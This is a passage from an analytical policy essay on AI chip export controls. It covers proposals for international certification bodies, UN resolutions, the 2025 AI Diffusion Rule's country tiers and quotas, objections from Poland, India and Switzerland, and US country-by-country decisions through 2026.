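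Trager and colleagues cite two successes. The number of civil aviation accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. The aviation figure is impressive, though better aircraft must explain much of it. The FATF figure is weaker evidence, because a country can pass the recommended laws and still have plenty of money laundering. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the trend in money laundering is hard to measure, and that the great powers agree much more about air safety than about AI.

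In principle, the plan meets the demand for public criteria well, because Brazil could read the standards and see what it had to do. But Trager and colleagues describe certification as a "necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for exports of AI technology. Brazil would therefore be certain of refusal if it failed the standards, but the United States could still refuse it chips for its own reasons if it passed. A country with secret technical knowledge could also recommend a rule to the IAIO without explaining why it was needed, so some standards might have no stated reasons.

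Participation would be substantial but unequal. The board would include countries with and without leading AI industries, as well as technical experts and civil society. The most advanced countries might have reserved seats, as on the IAEA's board. Trager and colleagues also discuss weighted voting and decisions by consensus, and say that powerful states may not join unless they get extra influence.

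The plan is weakest on review, because it relies on a new audit and does not give a country that fails an independent panel to appeal to. Trade law might fill part of this gap. A ban on AI products from uncertified countries would closely resemble the American ban on shrimp, and in that case the WTO's judges required the United States to give affected countries reasons and a hearing. Trager and colleagues argue that their trade bans would fit the WTO's exceptions for safety and for security. If so, a country that could not export its AI products might have a claim to fair procedure, but a country refused chips on security grounds probably would not.

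FATF's critics would add that audits of this kind tend to fail poor countries. The IAIO's offer to monitor firms on a country's behalf would partly address this by letting a small state share the cost of expertise. But that state would then depend on the IAIO for the evidence the IAIO uses to certify it.

### A treaty for chips

The AI policy researcher Haydn Belfield thought certification needed stronger backing. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written in September 2024, Belfield (2025) pointed out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty backs the IAEA, but no such treaty backs ICAO or FATF. Belfield proposed an agency to set and monitor AI standards and a "Secure Chips Agreement" to enforce them. Members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that had not met the standards.

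The agreement would need only a few founders, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the key steps in making the chips. If an excluded country later complies, "the participating states can reassess". This wording leaves the decision with the suppliers and does not oblige them to reopen a case.

Belfield expected critics to call the agreement unfair because some states would decide what others could have, a complaint also made about the nuclear treaty. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent losing access because they lacked a suitable AI regulator. Belfield replied that American controls already existed and were likely to stay, and that the agreement would at least offer a way out of them.

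This is a good reply for countries that already needed licences in 2024, but it is weaker for Brazil or Malaysia, which could buy the same chips without a licence at the time. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, and under the export side of Trager's plan, they would have had to pass a test to keep that access.

### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, tried to make the bargain more attractive. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, took the name from "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on sharing nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

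- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon.
- The countries that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
- Members would together keep dangerous AI systems out of the hands of non-members, partly through controls on chips and cloud computing.

A country such as Kenya would accept regulation and the export rules in return for benefits. O'Keefe lists cheaper access to leading models, help adapting them to local needs, data-centre capacity to run them, training for officials and engineers, and cash. Recipients could choose among these, since their needs differ.

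Members would negotiate the safety standards, and an intergovernmental organisation would issue them. Each government would then put them into its own law. To check compliance, the organisation's experts would carry out inspections, members would evaluate one another, and powerful states such as the United States would use their intelligence and diplomacy. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. O'Keefe does not describe a hearing before expulsion or a way to rejoin.

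Participation is the best part of the plan. O'Keefe wants the countries likely to receive benefits to be "in the driver's seat" when members decide what to share, and to be well represented from the start in shaping the whole package. Since the package includes the export rules, these countries would help shape those rules rather than only comment on a finished draft. O'Keefe also suggests that allies might want procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", which is close to what Kumar later called multilateral discipline.

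The criteria are less clear. Membership would be open to "most states" willing to accept the package, but O'Keefe does not settle whether to limit it to democracies. That choice would determine whether China, Vietnam and the Gulf monarchies are eligible, and governments cannot plan around the rule without knowing whether their form of government could exclude them. O'Keefe also offers CoCom as a model for the early stage. CoCom gave each member a veto but gave non-members no rights.

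In Frazier, O'Keefe and Patja's *Cullen O'Keefe on "Chips for Peace"* (2024), a podcast interview, law professor Kevin Frazier asked whether the plan was technological neocolonialism, with the United States telling everyone else to trust it and wait for their share. O'Keefe answered that this concern was why the plan put benefit-sharing before non-proliferation. He argued that the existing path was also unjust, because rich countries stood to collect most of the gains from AI while everyone shared the risk of a catastrophe. He conceded that without generous sharing, the plan ran "a huge risk of being unjust".

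The answer depends on rich countries keeping their promise, and the nuclear record gives buyers reason to doubt that they will. O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South feel programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short. Subsidised access to an American model would also last only as long as the supplier allowed it. O'Keefe prefers such arrangements because a country that received chips or a copy of a model could leave the agreement and keep them.

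Criticism also came from the opposite direction. JOLT Digest's *Seizing Global AI Regulation*, a comment by a Harvard law student, asked what the United States would gain by sharing its best technology with countries that might give nothing back or even use it against American interests. The comment also warned that excluded states might build their own chips and form a rival bloc. It still supported the plan, arguing that China would make its own offer if the United States did not. O'Keefe had similarly warned that China would seriously weaken Chips for Peace if it built an independent chip industry and stayed outside.

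No government has set up any of these schemes. Ansari's April 2026 survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, places international compute proposals "at the conceptual or early negotiation stage". It also finds that the tools most useful for checking compliance with a treaty are the least developed. A meter in each chip to record how much computing it had done would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to spread widely enough. The lack of such tools is a bigger problem for Belfield's agency, which would monitor data centres, than for Trager's, which would mainly examine laws and regulators. Politics better explains the lack of progress on Trager's plan.

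### What states asked for at the United Nations

Most of the people who wrote these plans worked at American and British institutions. Governments that wanted easier access to technology argued for it at the UN, where China had raised the issue before the chip controls began.

In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology, by 78 votes to 53 with 21 abstentions. The Assembly expressed concern that developing countries still faced "undue restrictions" on imports for peaceful purposes, urged states not to keep restrictions that conflicted with their treaty obligations, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The United States and most of its allies voted against the resolution, arguing that it would undermine the groups of countries that coordinate export controls. The Assembly passed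 a second resolution on the subject in December 2022, two months after the first chip rule, again over Western opposition.

The resolutions continued the old argument about peaceful uses under the nuclear treaty. They called for a discussion open to every UN member, which would have been a modest form of participation. They set no test for telling an undue restriction from a justified one, and they gave a refused country no way to appeal. China was also a supplier state with its own controls. In July 2023 it announced licence requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used to make some chips.

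General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and these had little practical effect. The Secretary-General published the views governments sent in, which were as divided as the vote. The clubs kept their rules, and the United States tightened its chip controls in 2023.

Resolutions on AI itself met less opposition. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote. On 1 July it did the same with a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, which had more than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States. The Chinese text called on richer countries to help poorer ones with skills, infrastructure and technology. It also called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. China could cite that phrase against the chip controls, while the United States could accept it because the text was not binding and did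 not mention export licences. In December 2024 China and Zambia started a group of supportive governments at the UN to follow up on the resolution. The follow-up has mainly involved training and cooperation, and it has given no country a right to chips.

In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, published *Governing AI for Humanity*. According to the report, none of the world's hundred largest computing clusters capable of training large AI models was in a developing country, a count that evidently excludes China. The report also found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the international AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, while 118 belonged to none.

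The advisory body recommended pooling compute to address the shortage. A global fund would take contributions of money and computing power, and a network of centres would give researchers and small companies access to machines and training. The body also recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among governments. None of its seven recommendations dealt with how supplier states should decide on export licences.

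Governments accepted the proposals for the panel and the dialogue, and the General Assembly established both in August 2025. They were more cautious about the fund. In the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted days after the report came out, they asked the Secretary-General only to develop options for voluntary financing. Even a well-financed fund would have had to buy its chips from the same few suppliers, and a centre in Vietnam or the Emirates would still have needed a licence from BIS.

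## The three-tier rule of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS extended its licence requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also sorted every country by how easily buyers there could get a licence or do without one. Exporters had until 15 May to comply, but two days before that deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so no exporter had to follow it. The rule is still probably the most detailed classification of countries for AI chips that any government has published.

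Eighteen foreign destinations made up the top tier. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions. China and the other D:5 countries, together with Macau, formed the bottom tier, where BIS kept its presumption of denial. The remaining countries, about 120 by Reuters' count, formed the middle tier and got a quota. The top-tier list also determined who could receive the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful unpublished AI models. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to companies based outside the top tier.

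### Eighteen destinations and two criteria

Ten of the eighteen were EU members: Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS said that these destinations met two criteria: their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the destinations had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the "common national security and foreign policy interests" of the United States and its partners.

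Polish officials could not have worked out from these criteria why Poland was missing. Every EU member applies the same EU regulation on exports of dual-use goods, so Poland's written controls were nearly identical to Germany's. Poland may have enforced them less well, but BIS published no assessment of any country's enforcement.

The second criterion is even harder to apply, because BIS never defined "ecosystem". BIS also worded the test in two ways. One version is about security interests, but six pages later the rule describes an ecosystem that encourages AI activities with "significant economic benefits". Switzerland, Israel and India could all have made a good case under the economic wording, but BIS could have relied on the security wording to answer that their companies' work did too little for American alliances, and nobody outside the government could have checked that claim.

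BIS's older country groups don't explain the choices either. Poland and India were both in A:5, the group that gets the easiest treatment for many other sensitive goods, while Taiwan was one step below, in A:6. Yet the AI rule put Taiwan in the top tier and Poland and India in the middle tier. Taiwan makes the chips, which is a sensible reason to treat it differently, but BIS did not give that reason.

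Outsiders had to guess why BIS left some EU countries out of the top tier. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported suggestions that these countries' leaders were friendly to Russia, or that the countries were close to non-allied ones and could serve as a smuggling route. The first explanation might fit Hungary, but neither does much to explain Portugal, which borders only Spain, or Luxembourg, which borders only Belgium, France and Germany. All four of those neighbours were in the top tier. BIS may have judged countries by the size of their AI industries, but that would make New Zealand's place in the top tier hard to explain.

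The rule contained no procedure for joining the eighteen countries in the top tier, and BIS would have had to amend its regulations to add a country. Four months earlier, in its licence exception for quantum computers and chipmaking items, BIS had told governments which controls to adopt if they wanted easier access. It could have written the first criterion of the AI rule in the same way. Instead it published a list with a general justification, which was too vague for an outsider to use to test whether a country qualified.

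### Ways to get more chips

A middle-tier government could seek a larger quota by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. BIS could then put the country on a second list and raise its quota by up to 100 percent. BIS did not publish a model assurance or say how much protection was enough. A company applying for a licence could prompt talks on an assurance by giving BIS the names of foreign officials to contact.

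The second list was empty when BIS issued the rule and still empty in the 25 February 2025 version of BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025). Any country added to it would have stayed in the middle tier, with a licence requirement and a ceiling.

Companies had a clearer path than countries. A company that owned the chips in a data centre could apply to become a "validated end user" and then receive large shipments without a licence for each one. BIS published the security guidelines these companies would have to follow. According to *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025), by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, the guidelines included a strict American federal cybersecurity standard, physical security modelled on the American military's and a supply chain independent of China.

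The rule offered companies two kinds of authorisation. A company based in a top-tier country could get a universal authorisation, which let it build data centres almost anywhere outside the bottom tier. It could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any single country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies from the middle tier could get a national authorisation, with a separate limit in each country where they operated.

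An Indian company could therefore get more chips by meeting published conditions, while the Indian government had to negotiate.

### What the quota allowed

Each middle-tier country's quota was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,840, that comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900

This is the source of the figure of 50,000 chips that newspapers reported. The other limits convert in the same way:

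| Route for a middle-tier buyer | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence | 26.9 million a year per buyer | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million per country | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences after government assurances | Up to 1.58 billion per country | 100,000 |
| National company authorisation | 633 million per company in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

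By 2027 a single authorised company could have held more than six times its host country's ordinary quota. Its chips did not count against that quota. Small orders did not count either, because BIS added up only the chips it had licensed.

More powerful chips would have used up the quota faster. An executive at an American chip company told the Carnegie Endowment that India would reach its quota with roughly 17,000 next-generation processors. That implies a TPP of about 46,000 each, three times that of an H100. The executive expected India to exceed the quota soon, partly because demand for chips to run AI systems for large numbers of users was growing.

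India and Luxembourg had the same quota of 50,000 H100s. India has about 1.46 billion people and Luxembourg about 680,000, so the quota would have allowed one H100 for every 29,000 people in India and one for every 14 in Luxembourg, a more than 2,000-fold difference.

BIS ignored population when it set the quotas because it was trying to keep anyone from building a cluster large enough to train a leading model in a country it did not fully trust. The size of such a cluster does not depend on the country's population, so a quota based on population would have given India enough chips for many such clusters.

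The quota covered all of a country's licensed chips, not just those in large clusters. A company that runs a chatbot for farmers needs more chips as more farmers use it, so a large country can reach a flat limit without anyone training a leading model. Company authorisations would have eased this problem for India, which has more firms able to meet the conditions than Luxembourg does. But each authorisation required another American decision, and the Takshashila Institution argued that India would need continued talks with Washington to make authorisations predictable.

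The Indian government would not have controlled its own quota either. BIS would have approved licence applications in the order they arrived until the total reached 790 million, and then refused the rest. A foreign cloud company could have used most of India's quota before an Indian university applied.

### Who had a say

BIS said it had spent a year preparing the rule with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, the intelligence agencies and technical experts, but it named no foreign government among those it had consulted. The White House's fact sheet on the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), mentioned working with foreign governments on security standards for the AI industries they were building, but not on which tier they belonged in.

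Poland's digital ministry said nobody had consulted it, and its minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the United States had not informed Poland of the decision, according to *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), a report by the Polish press agency PAP. The European Commission, by contrast, said on the day of the announcement that it had already shared its concerns with the Biden administration. Press reports had described the tiers several days earlier, so the Commission may have raised its concerns in response to a leak.

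BIS took comments only after issuing the rule. Fortune (2025) compared this kind of "interim final rule" to an emergency measure issued before industry can give its opinion. BIS also held an online public briefing on 15 January (*Public Briefing on Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). The comment deadline and the compliance date were both 15 May 2025, so a government had four months to argue its case before the quotas took effect. This timing was better than that of the November 2026 rule, which took effect two months before comments closed.

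Companies commented on the rule. The AI developer Anthropic, for instance, filed a comment at the end of April that supported the controls. It wanted middle-tier countries with secure data centres to get more chips through agreements between governments, but also wanted to lower the limit on orders placed without a licence.

It is less clear whether any foreign government filed a formal comment. Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reported that the new Trump administration would review feedback from Poland, other countries and companies until 15 May. Polish ministers described this period as talks, and they may have relied on diplomats instead of submitting public comments. A government with good access in Washington would probably prefer a private meeting to a letter that BIS could file with those from trade associations. But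 if governments make their case in private, other countries cannot see which arguments worked.

### What the excluded governments wanted

The rule put ten EU members in the top tier and seventeen in the middle tier. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a February debate, lists the seventeen, which include Austria and Slovenia. Members of the Parliament objected that the division threatened the EU's single market, in which goods and companies are supposed to move freely between member states.

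The details of the rule support their objection. The rule classified companies by where they had their headquarters as well as by where the chips went, so a Czech company could not avoid the quota by building its data centre in Munich. A German buyer using the top-tier exemption had to promise not to pass its chips on to a company in Prague without American permission. It also had to promise not to rent a Czech company enough computing power to train a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

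The Commission asked for unlimited access for all EU member states. In their *Joint Statement*, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioners for technology and trade, argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and "not a security risk". In the *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the three Baltic ministers complained more narrowly about their countries' absence from the list and the "artificial divisions" it could create.

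Poland pressed hardest and most clearly asked for reasons. Its embassy asked Washington why Poland was in the second tier, and Gawkowski said that the United States should treat all EU countries the same way. On 15 January a deputy foreign minister raised the matter with the American ambassador, who promised further consultations, according to the Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski’s meeting* (2025). Two months later the deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, told Reuters that the outgoing administration had been unable to give "a specific reason", as Barbara Erling reported.

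Standerski expected Poland to use less than 10 percent of its chip limit in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning*. He worried that "arbitrary" American decisions made it hard to plan further ahead. The Polish foreign-policy institute PISM (2025) also expected little short-term effect but possible harm to Poland's plans for 2035.

Switzerland was in a similar position. Its Alps supercomputer had 10,752 Nvidia chips, each containing an H100-type processor, so the Swiss quota would have covered more than four new machines of that size. But BIS had set no quotas for the years after 2027, and the supercomputing centre told Swissinfo that lasting restrictions might affect an upgrade between 2028 and 2032. Swissinfo reported that the economics minister, Guy Parmelin, contacted the American government to try to overturn the decision, and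 that Switzerland hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms. Many other countries in the middle tier could not easily afford to hire such a firm.

India's first public response was more cautious, with official sources saying only that the government was evaluating the impact, according to Republic World's *Government Evaluates Impact of US AI Chip Restrictions on India’s AI Vision* (2025). India had more reason than Poland to worry about the number of chips. The Carnegie Endowment found that the predominant view in India was that the rule would hold back American companies' data centres and make it harder to develop AI models in the country. Building these data centres and developing AI models in India were both goals of TRUST, a technology partnership that India and the United States announced in February 2025.

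These governments mostly wanted a better tier or an end to the limits. None of their public statements asked for a vote on the criteria or a permanent procedure for reviewing a country's tier. Kumar's demands for participation and review therefore go well beyond what excluded states requested in early 2025. Those states may have thought such requests hopeless, or believed they could get better terms by negotiating alone.

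### No appeal for a country

A government whose diplomacy failed had almost no recourse in American law. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting a final version. Anyone harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or badly reasoned. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on both rulemaking and court review (50 U.S.C. 4821). BIS cited that provision when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule without first taking comments.

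The same act calls for export rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and BIS quoted this phrase to explain why it was delaying the compliance date until May. But Poland could not have sued on the ground that "ecosystem" was too vague to be transparent, because ordinary court review was excluded. The President must explain proposed changes in the export regulations to two committees of Congress, though the law does not require an explanation to the countries concerned.

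Courts can still hear claims that an agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it or violated the Constitution. The first kind of claim is very hard to win. The second would probably fail if a foreign government brought it, because a federal appeals court held in 2002 that foreign states are not "persons" with a constitutional right to due process.

Foreign companies have better procedures for challenging their status than foreign countries do. A company on the Entity List can petition in writing for its removal. A committee of officials from several departments considers the petition, and BIS must send the company a written decision. The procedure favours the government, since the committee can add a company by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote. Some companies have still been removed.

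Court review is weak even for listed companies. Changji Esquel, a Chinese yarn maker that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour, argued that the law did not allow listing on human-rights grounds. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing, because it could step in only if BIS had clearly exceeded its powers.

A country in the middle tier had no formal right to petition for a change in its placement. BIS hears appeals from people harmed by its individual decisions, but not challenges to regulations, and the list of eighteen top-tier countries was part of a regulation. Poland, which was in the middle tier, could ask BIS to change the list at any time, but BIS had no duty to answer. The rule provided for an annual review of the quotas by BIS and the Departments of State, Energy and Defense, but Poland could not have started that review or taken part in it.

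Under American law, a country has more procedural protections when it wants to sell shrimp to the United States than when it wants to buy advanced AI chips.

### The designers' defence

The Biden administration argued that it had to control chip exports to countries other than China because chips could reach China from almost anywhere. BIS pointed to Chinese companies that had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in countries without restrictions. It saw some risk even in allied countries with strong export controls. With a worldwide licence requirement, officials could see where large numbers of chips were going and attach security conditions to the sales.

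The administration also wanted American technology to spread. The White House wrote that the world's AI should run "on American rails", and BIS tried to avoid restricting ordinary buyers. A university or hospital could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. BIS set the company quotas about twelve months behind the cluster sizes it expected leading developers to need, so authorised companies abroad could have trained strong models but not the most advanced ones.

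The quotas' one advantage was that they gave some countries more certainty. Since October 2023, buyers in Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had needed licences, and their governments had no published figure for how many chips BIS would approve. The new rule set a public cap for these countries, with a presumption of approval up to it, and BIS promised to post running totals online. Poland, India and Switzerland had been able to buy without a licence, so the rule only made them worse off.

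This is a fairly strong defence of having limits and publishing them, but a much weaker defence of the choice of countries. BIS could have kept the same quotas and security conditions while telling Poland which of the two criteria it had failed. Some of the evidence may have been secret, but even a short summary would have given Polish officials something to answer or fix.

### Two days before the deadline

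The Trump administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025. The main reasons given in BIS's press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), were that the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, and that they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised access for "trusted foreign countries". BIS planned a replacement but did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026.

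The second reason was close to what the excluded governments had been saying. PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland* reports that Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, had discussed the matter with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and was glad that Rubio had taken Poland's arguments into account. Poland's influence is hard to judge because American companies had also lobbied against the rule and the administration was reversing many of its predecessor's policies. BIS did not criticise the two criteria for being vague, define "trusted", or suggest that countries should help write the next criteria.

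BIS abandoned the tiers in a press release before the comment period had ended. It could do so under the same law that had allowed it to create them without consulting Poland. The reversal suited the countries in the middle tier, but a government that had spent those months negotiating assurances would have had no way to hold the United States to the bargain.

In India, Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) argued that the government should reconsider its emphasis on buying processors for a national stock, because Indian companies could now get all the chips they needed. The institution had feared that the rule would cause talent and investment to move from India to top-tier countries. Nobody can tell how large that effect would have been, or whether the quotas would have reduced smuggling. The empty second list is weak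 evidence of how hard it was to give acceptable assurances, because governments had had only six weeks by the date of that version, during a change of administration in Washington.

The governments' reactions are better evidence, because officials expected the quotas to apply from May and had to decide how much they minded. Sikorski said afterwards that Poland's quota had been "five times more than we need" and called the affair "a storm in a teacup". He said the Poles had been annoyed that there were "some categories and groups".

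## Country decisions after the tiers, May 2025 to December 2026

BIS dropped the tiers in May 2025 but kept its 2023 controls. Buyers in countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) therefore still needed licences for advanced AI chips, while buyers in most other countries did not. BIS had promised a replacement but never issued one. Over the next eighteen months, the United States eased or tightened access for a few countries at a time, through deals with their governments or rules that named them.

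### The Gulf agreements

On 15 May 2025, President Trump attended the unveiling of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first data centre would draw 1 gigawatt of power, and the full campus would eventually draw 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

The agreement behind the campus, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, is only a few paragraphs long. The two governments promised "robust US security standards", easier investment in the United States for Emirati funds, and a working group to monitor progress, but did not specify a number of chips. A longer announcement, the department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserved the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. The UAE also agreed to prevent diversion and to help check who was using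 the machines.

As part of the deal, the UAE agreed to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, according to a White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Sources told Reuters that the country might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. Under the tiers, it would have had a quota of about 50,000 H100s for three years.

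The chips came slowly because each sale still needed a licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, and to Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward*. The quota for a middle-tier country was roughly 17,000 next-generation processors, so each company's limit was about twice a whole country's quota.

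Both companies had wanted far more chips. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in the online national security law journal Just Security, reports that G42 had earlier requested 100,000 a year and that Humain had publicised a plan for 600,000 over three years. It also reports that the Commerce Department approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. A government with less to invest could learn from this that investment helps, but not how much it would need to invest or whether good export controls could make up for a shortfall.

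### Case-by-case sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about that level. To get this review, an exporter has to certify several things, including that:

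- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and selling it to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers.
- Shipments of the chip to China and Macau will total no more than 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote use.
- An independent American laboratory will test the chips in the United States before they leave.

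These conditions are fairly clear, and an exporter can plan around most of them. But they concern the chip, the seller and the buyer, so China, which stayed in Country Group D:5, did not have to change its own policies.

The rule applied case-by-case review only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore still faced a presumption of denial for an H200 that its parent could apply to receive in Shanghai. Other D:5 countries, such as Lebanon, also stayed under the presumption of denial, so on paper a Lebanese university had a worse chance of getting an H200 than a Chinese one.

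The stated purpose helps explain this. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), and China is a much larger market for Nvidia than Lebanon is. The United States also stood to collect money, because a presidential proclamation issued the same week put a 25 percent tariff on covered advanced chips imported for customers outside the country, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). A chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States for its laboratory test before it can go to China.

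### A draft rule and an export programme

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule on AI chip exports worldwide. Reuters saw a document describing a possible condition for exports of 200,000 chips or more, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026). The foreign government would have to commit to investing in American AI data centres or provide security assurances.

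This would have made something like the Emirati bargain a general rule, and other governments could at least have read the terms in advance. But investment is a strange test for access to a sensitive technology, since a rich country with poor customs control could pass it.

The department withdrew the draft on 13 March. A government website listed the withdrawal without a reason, according to Freifeld's *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* (2026). An official called discussion of the draft preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule and would focus on other rules.

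Meanwhile, the administration was trying to sell more American AI abroad. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which supports "full-stack" packages of chips, models, security and applications. Groups of companies apply with proposals that must identify the countries or regional blocs they want to sell to (Federal Register, 2025). In the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, the government offered to present approved packages to foreign buyers.

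Kim (2026) reported in *US to Seek ‘Full-Stack’ AI Export Package Proposals From April 1* that approved groups may also get better access to federal credit and priority when BIS reviews their export licences. The department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

The programme doesn't reclassify any country, and its packages remain subject to export controls. But it could affect how quickly a country gets chips, because if an American consortium chose that country as a market, the sale might move ahead of others in the queue. Companies have commercial reasons to choose large and wealthy markets. If nobody proposed to supply a small country, no official would have turned it down, so it would have no decision to contest.

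### The rule nobody had repealed

BIS had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule by press release, so the rule's text remained in the regulations. This caused a problem with Chinese companies abroad, which since November 2023 had needed licences for advanced chips almost wherever they operated. The rule had moved part of that requirement into a new worldwide one, which BIS then said it would not enforce.

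On 31 May 2026, BIS said that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia still needed a licence. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that the requirement predated the tiers and had never lapsed.

Reuters had reported on whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through their subsidiaries without the required licences, according to Quartz (2026). BIS treated its guidance as a reminder of existing law. But it also told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice", which suggests it expected that some had misunderstood the law.

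For a year, exporters had to work out from a press release which parts of a published regulation were in force. The regulations also still required a licence for chips sent to countries outside the 2023 groups, such as Malaysia and Poland, and those countries kept their access only because BIS had promised not to enforce that requirement.

### The UAE moves up

On 10 July 2026 BIS took the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological weapons and missiles. It put the country in A:5, the group that includes most of America's close allies. The reasons it gave in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) were of three kinds:

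- **Military.** The UAE had worked with the United States against Iran and the groups Iran supports. It became a Major Defense Partner in 2024 and had played a "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the recent American campaign against Iran.
- **Commercial.** It is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East, and BIS valued its investment in the United States at over $1 trillion.
- **Export controls.** BIS called it a "regional leader" in controlling trade in sensitive goods, and noted that an American export control officer works there with the local authorities.

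BIS gave much fuller reasons here than it had for choosing the eighteen top-tier countries in 2025, but they still do not set criteria that a country must meet. Saudi Arabia could not tell from them how much military help or investment would earn it the same status, or whether BIS would accept better export controls instead.

BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips sent to the UAE despite the country's move to A:5, but it exempted a list of approved recipients. The list includes Emirati government agencies, though that entry does not cover state-owned companies. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 have their own entries, which expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. The list also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

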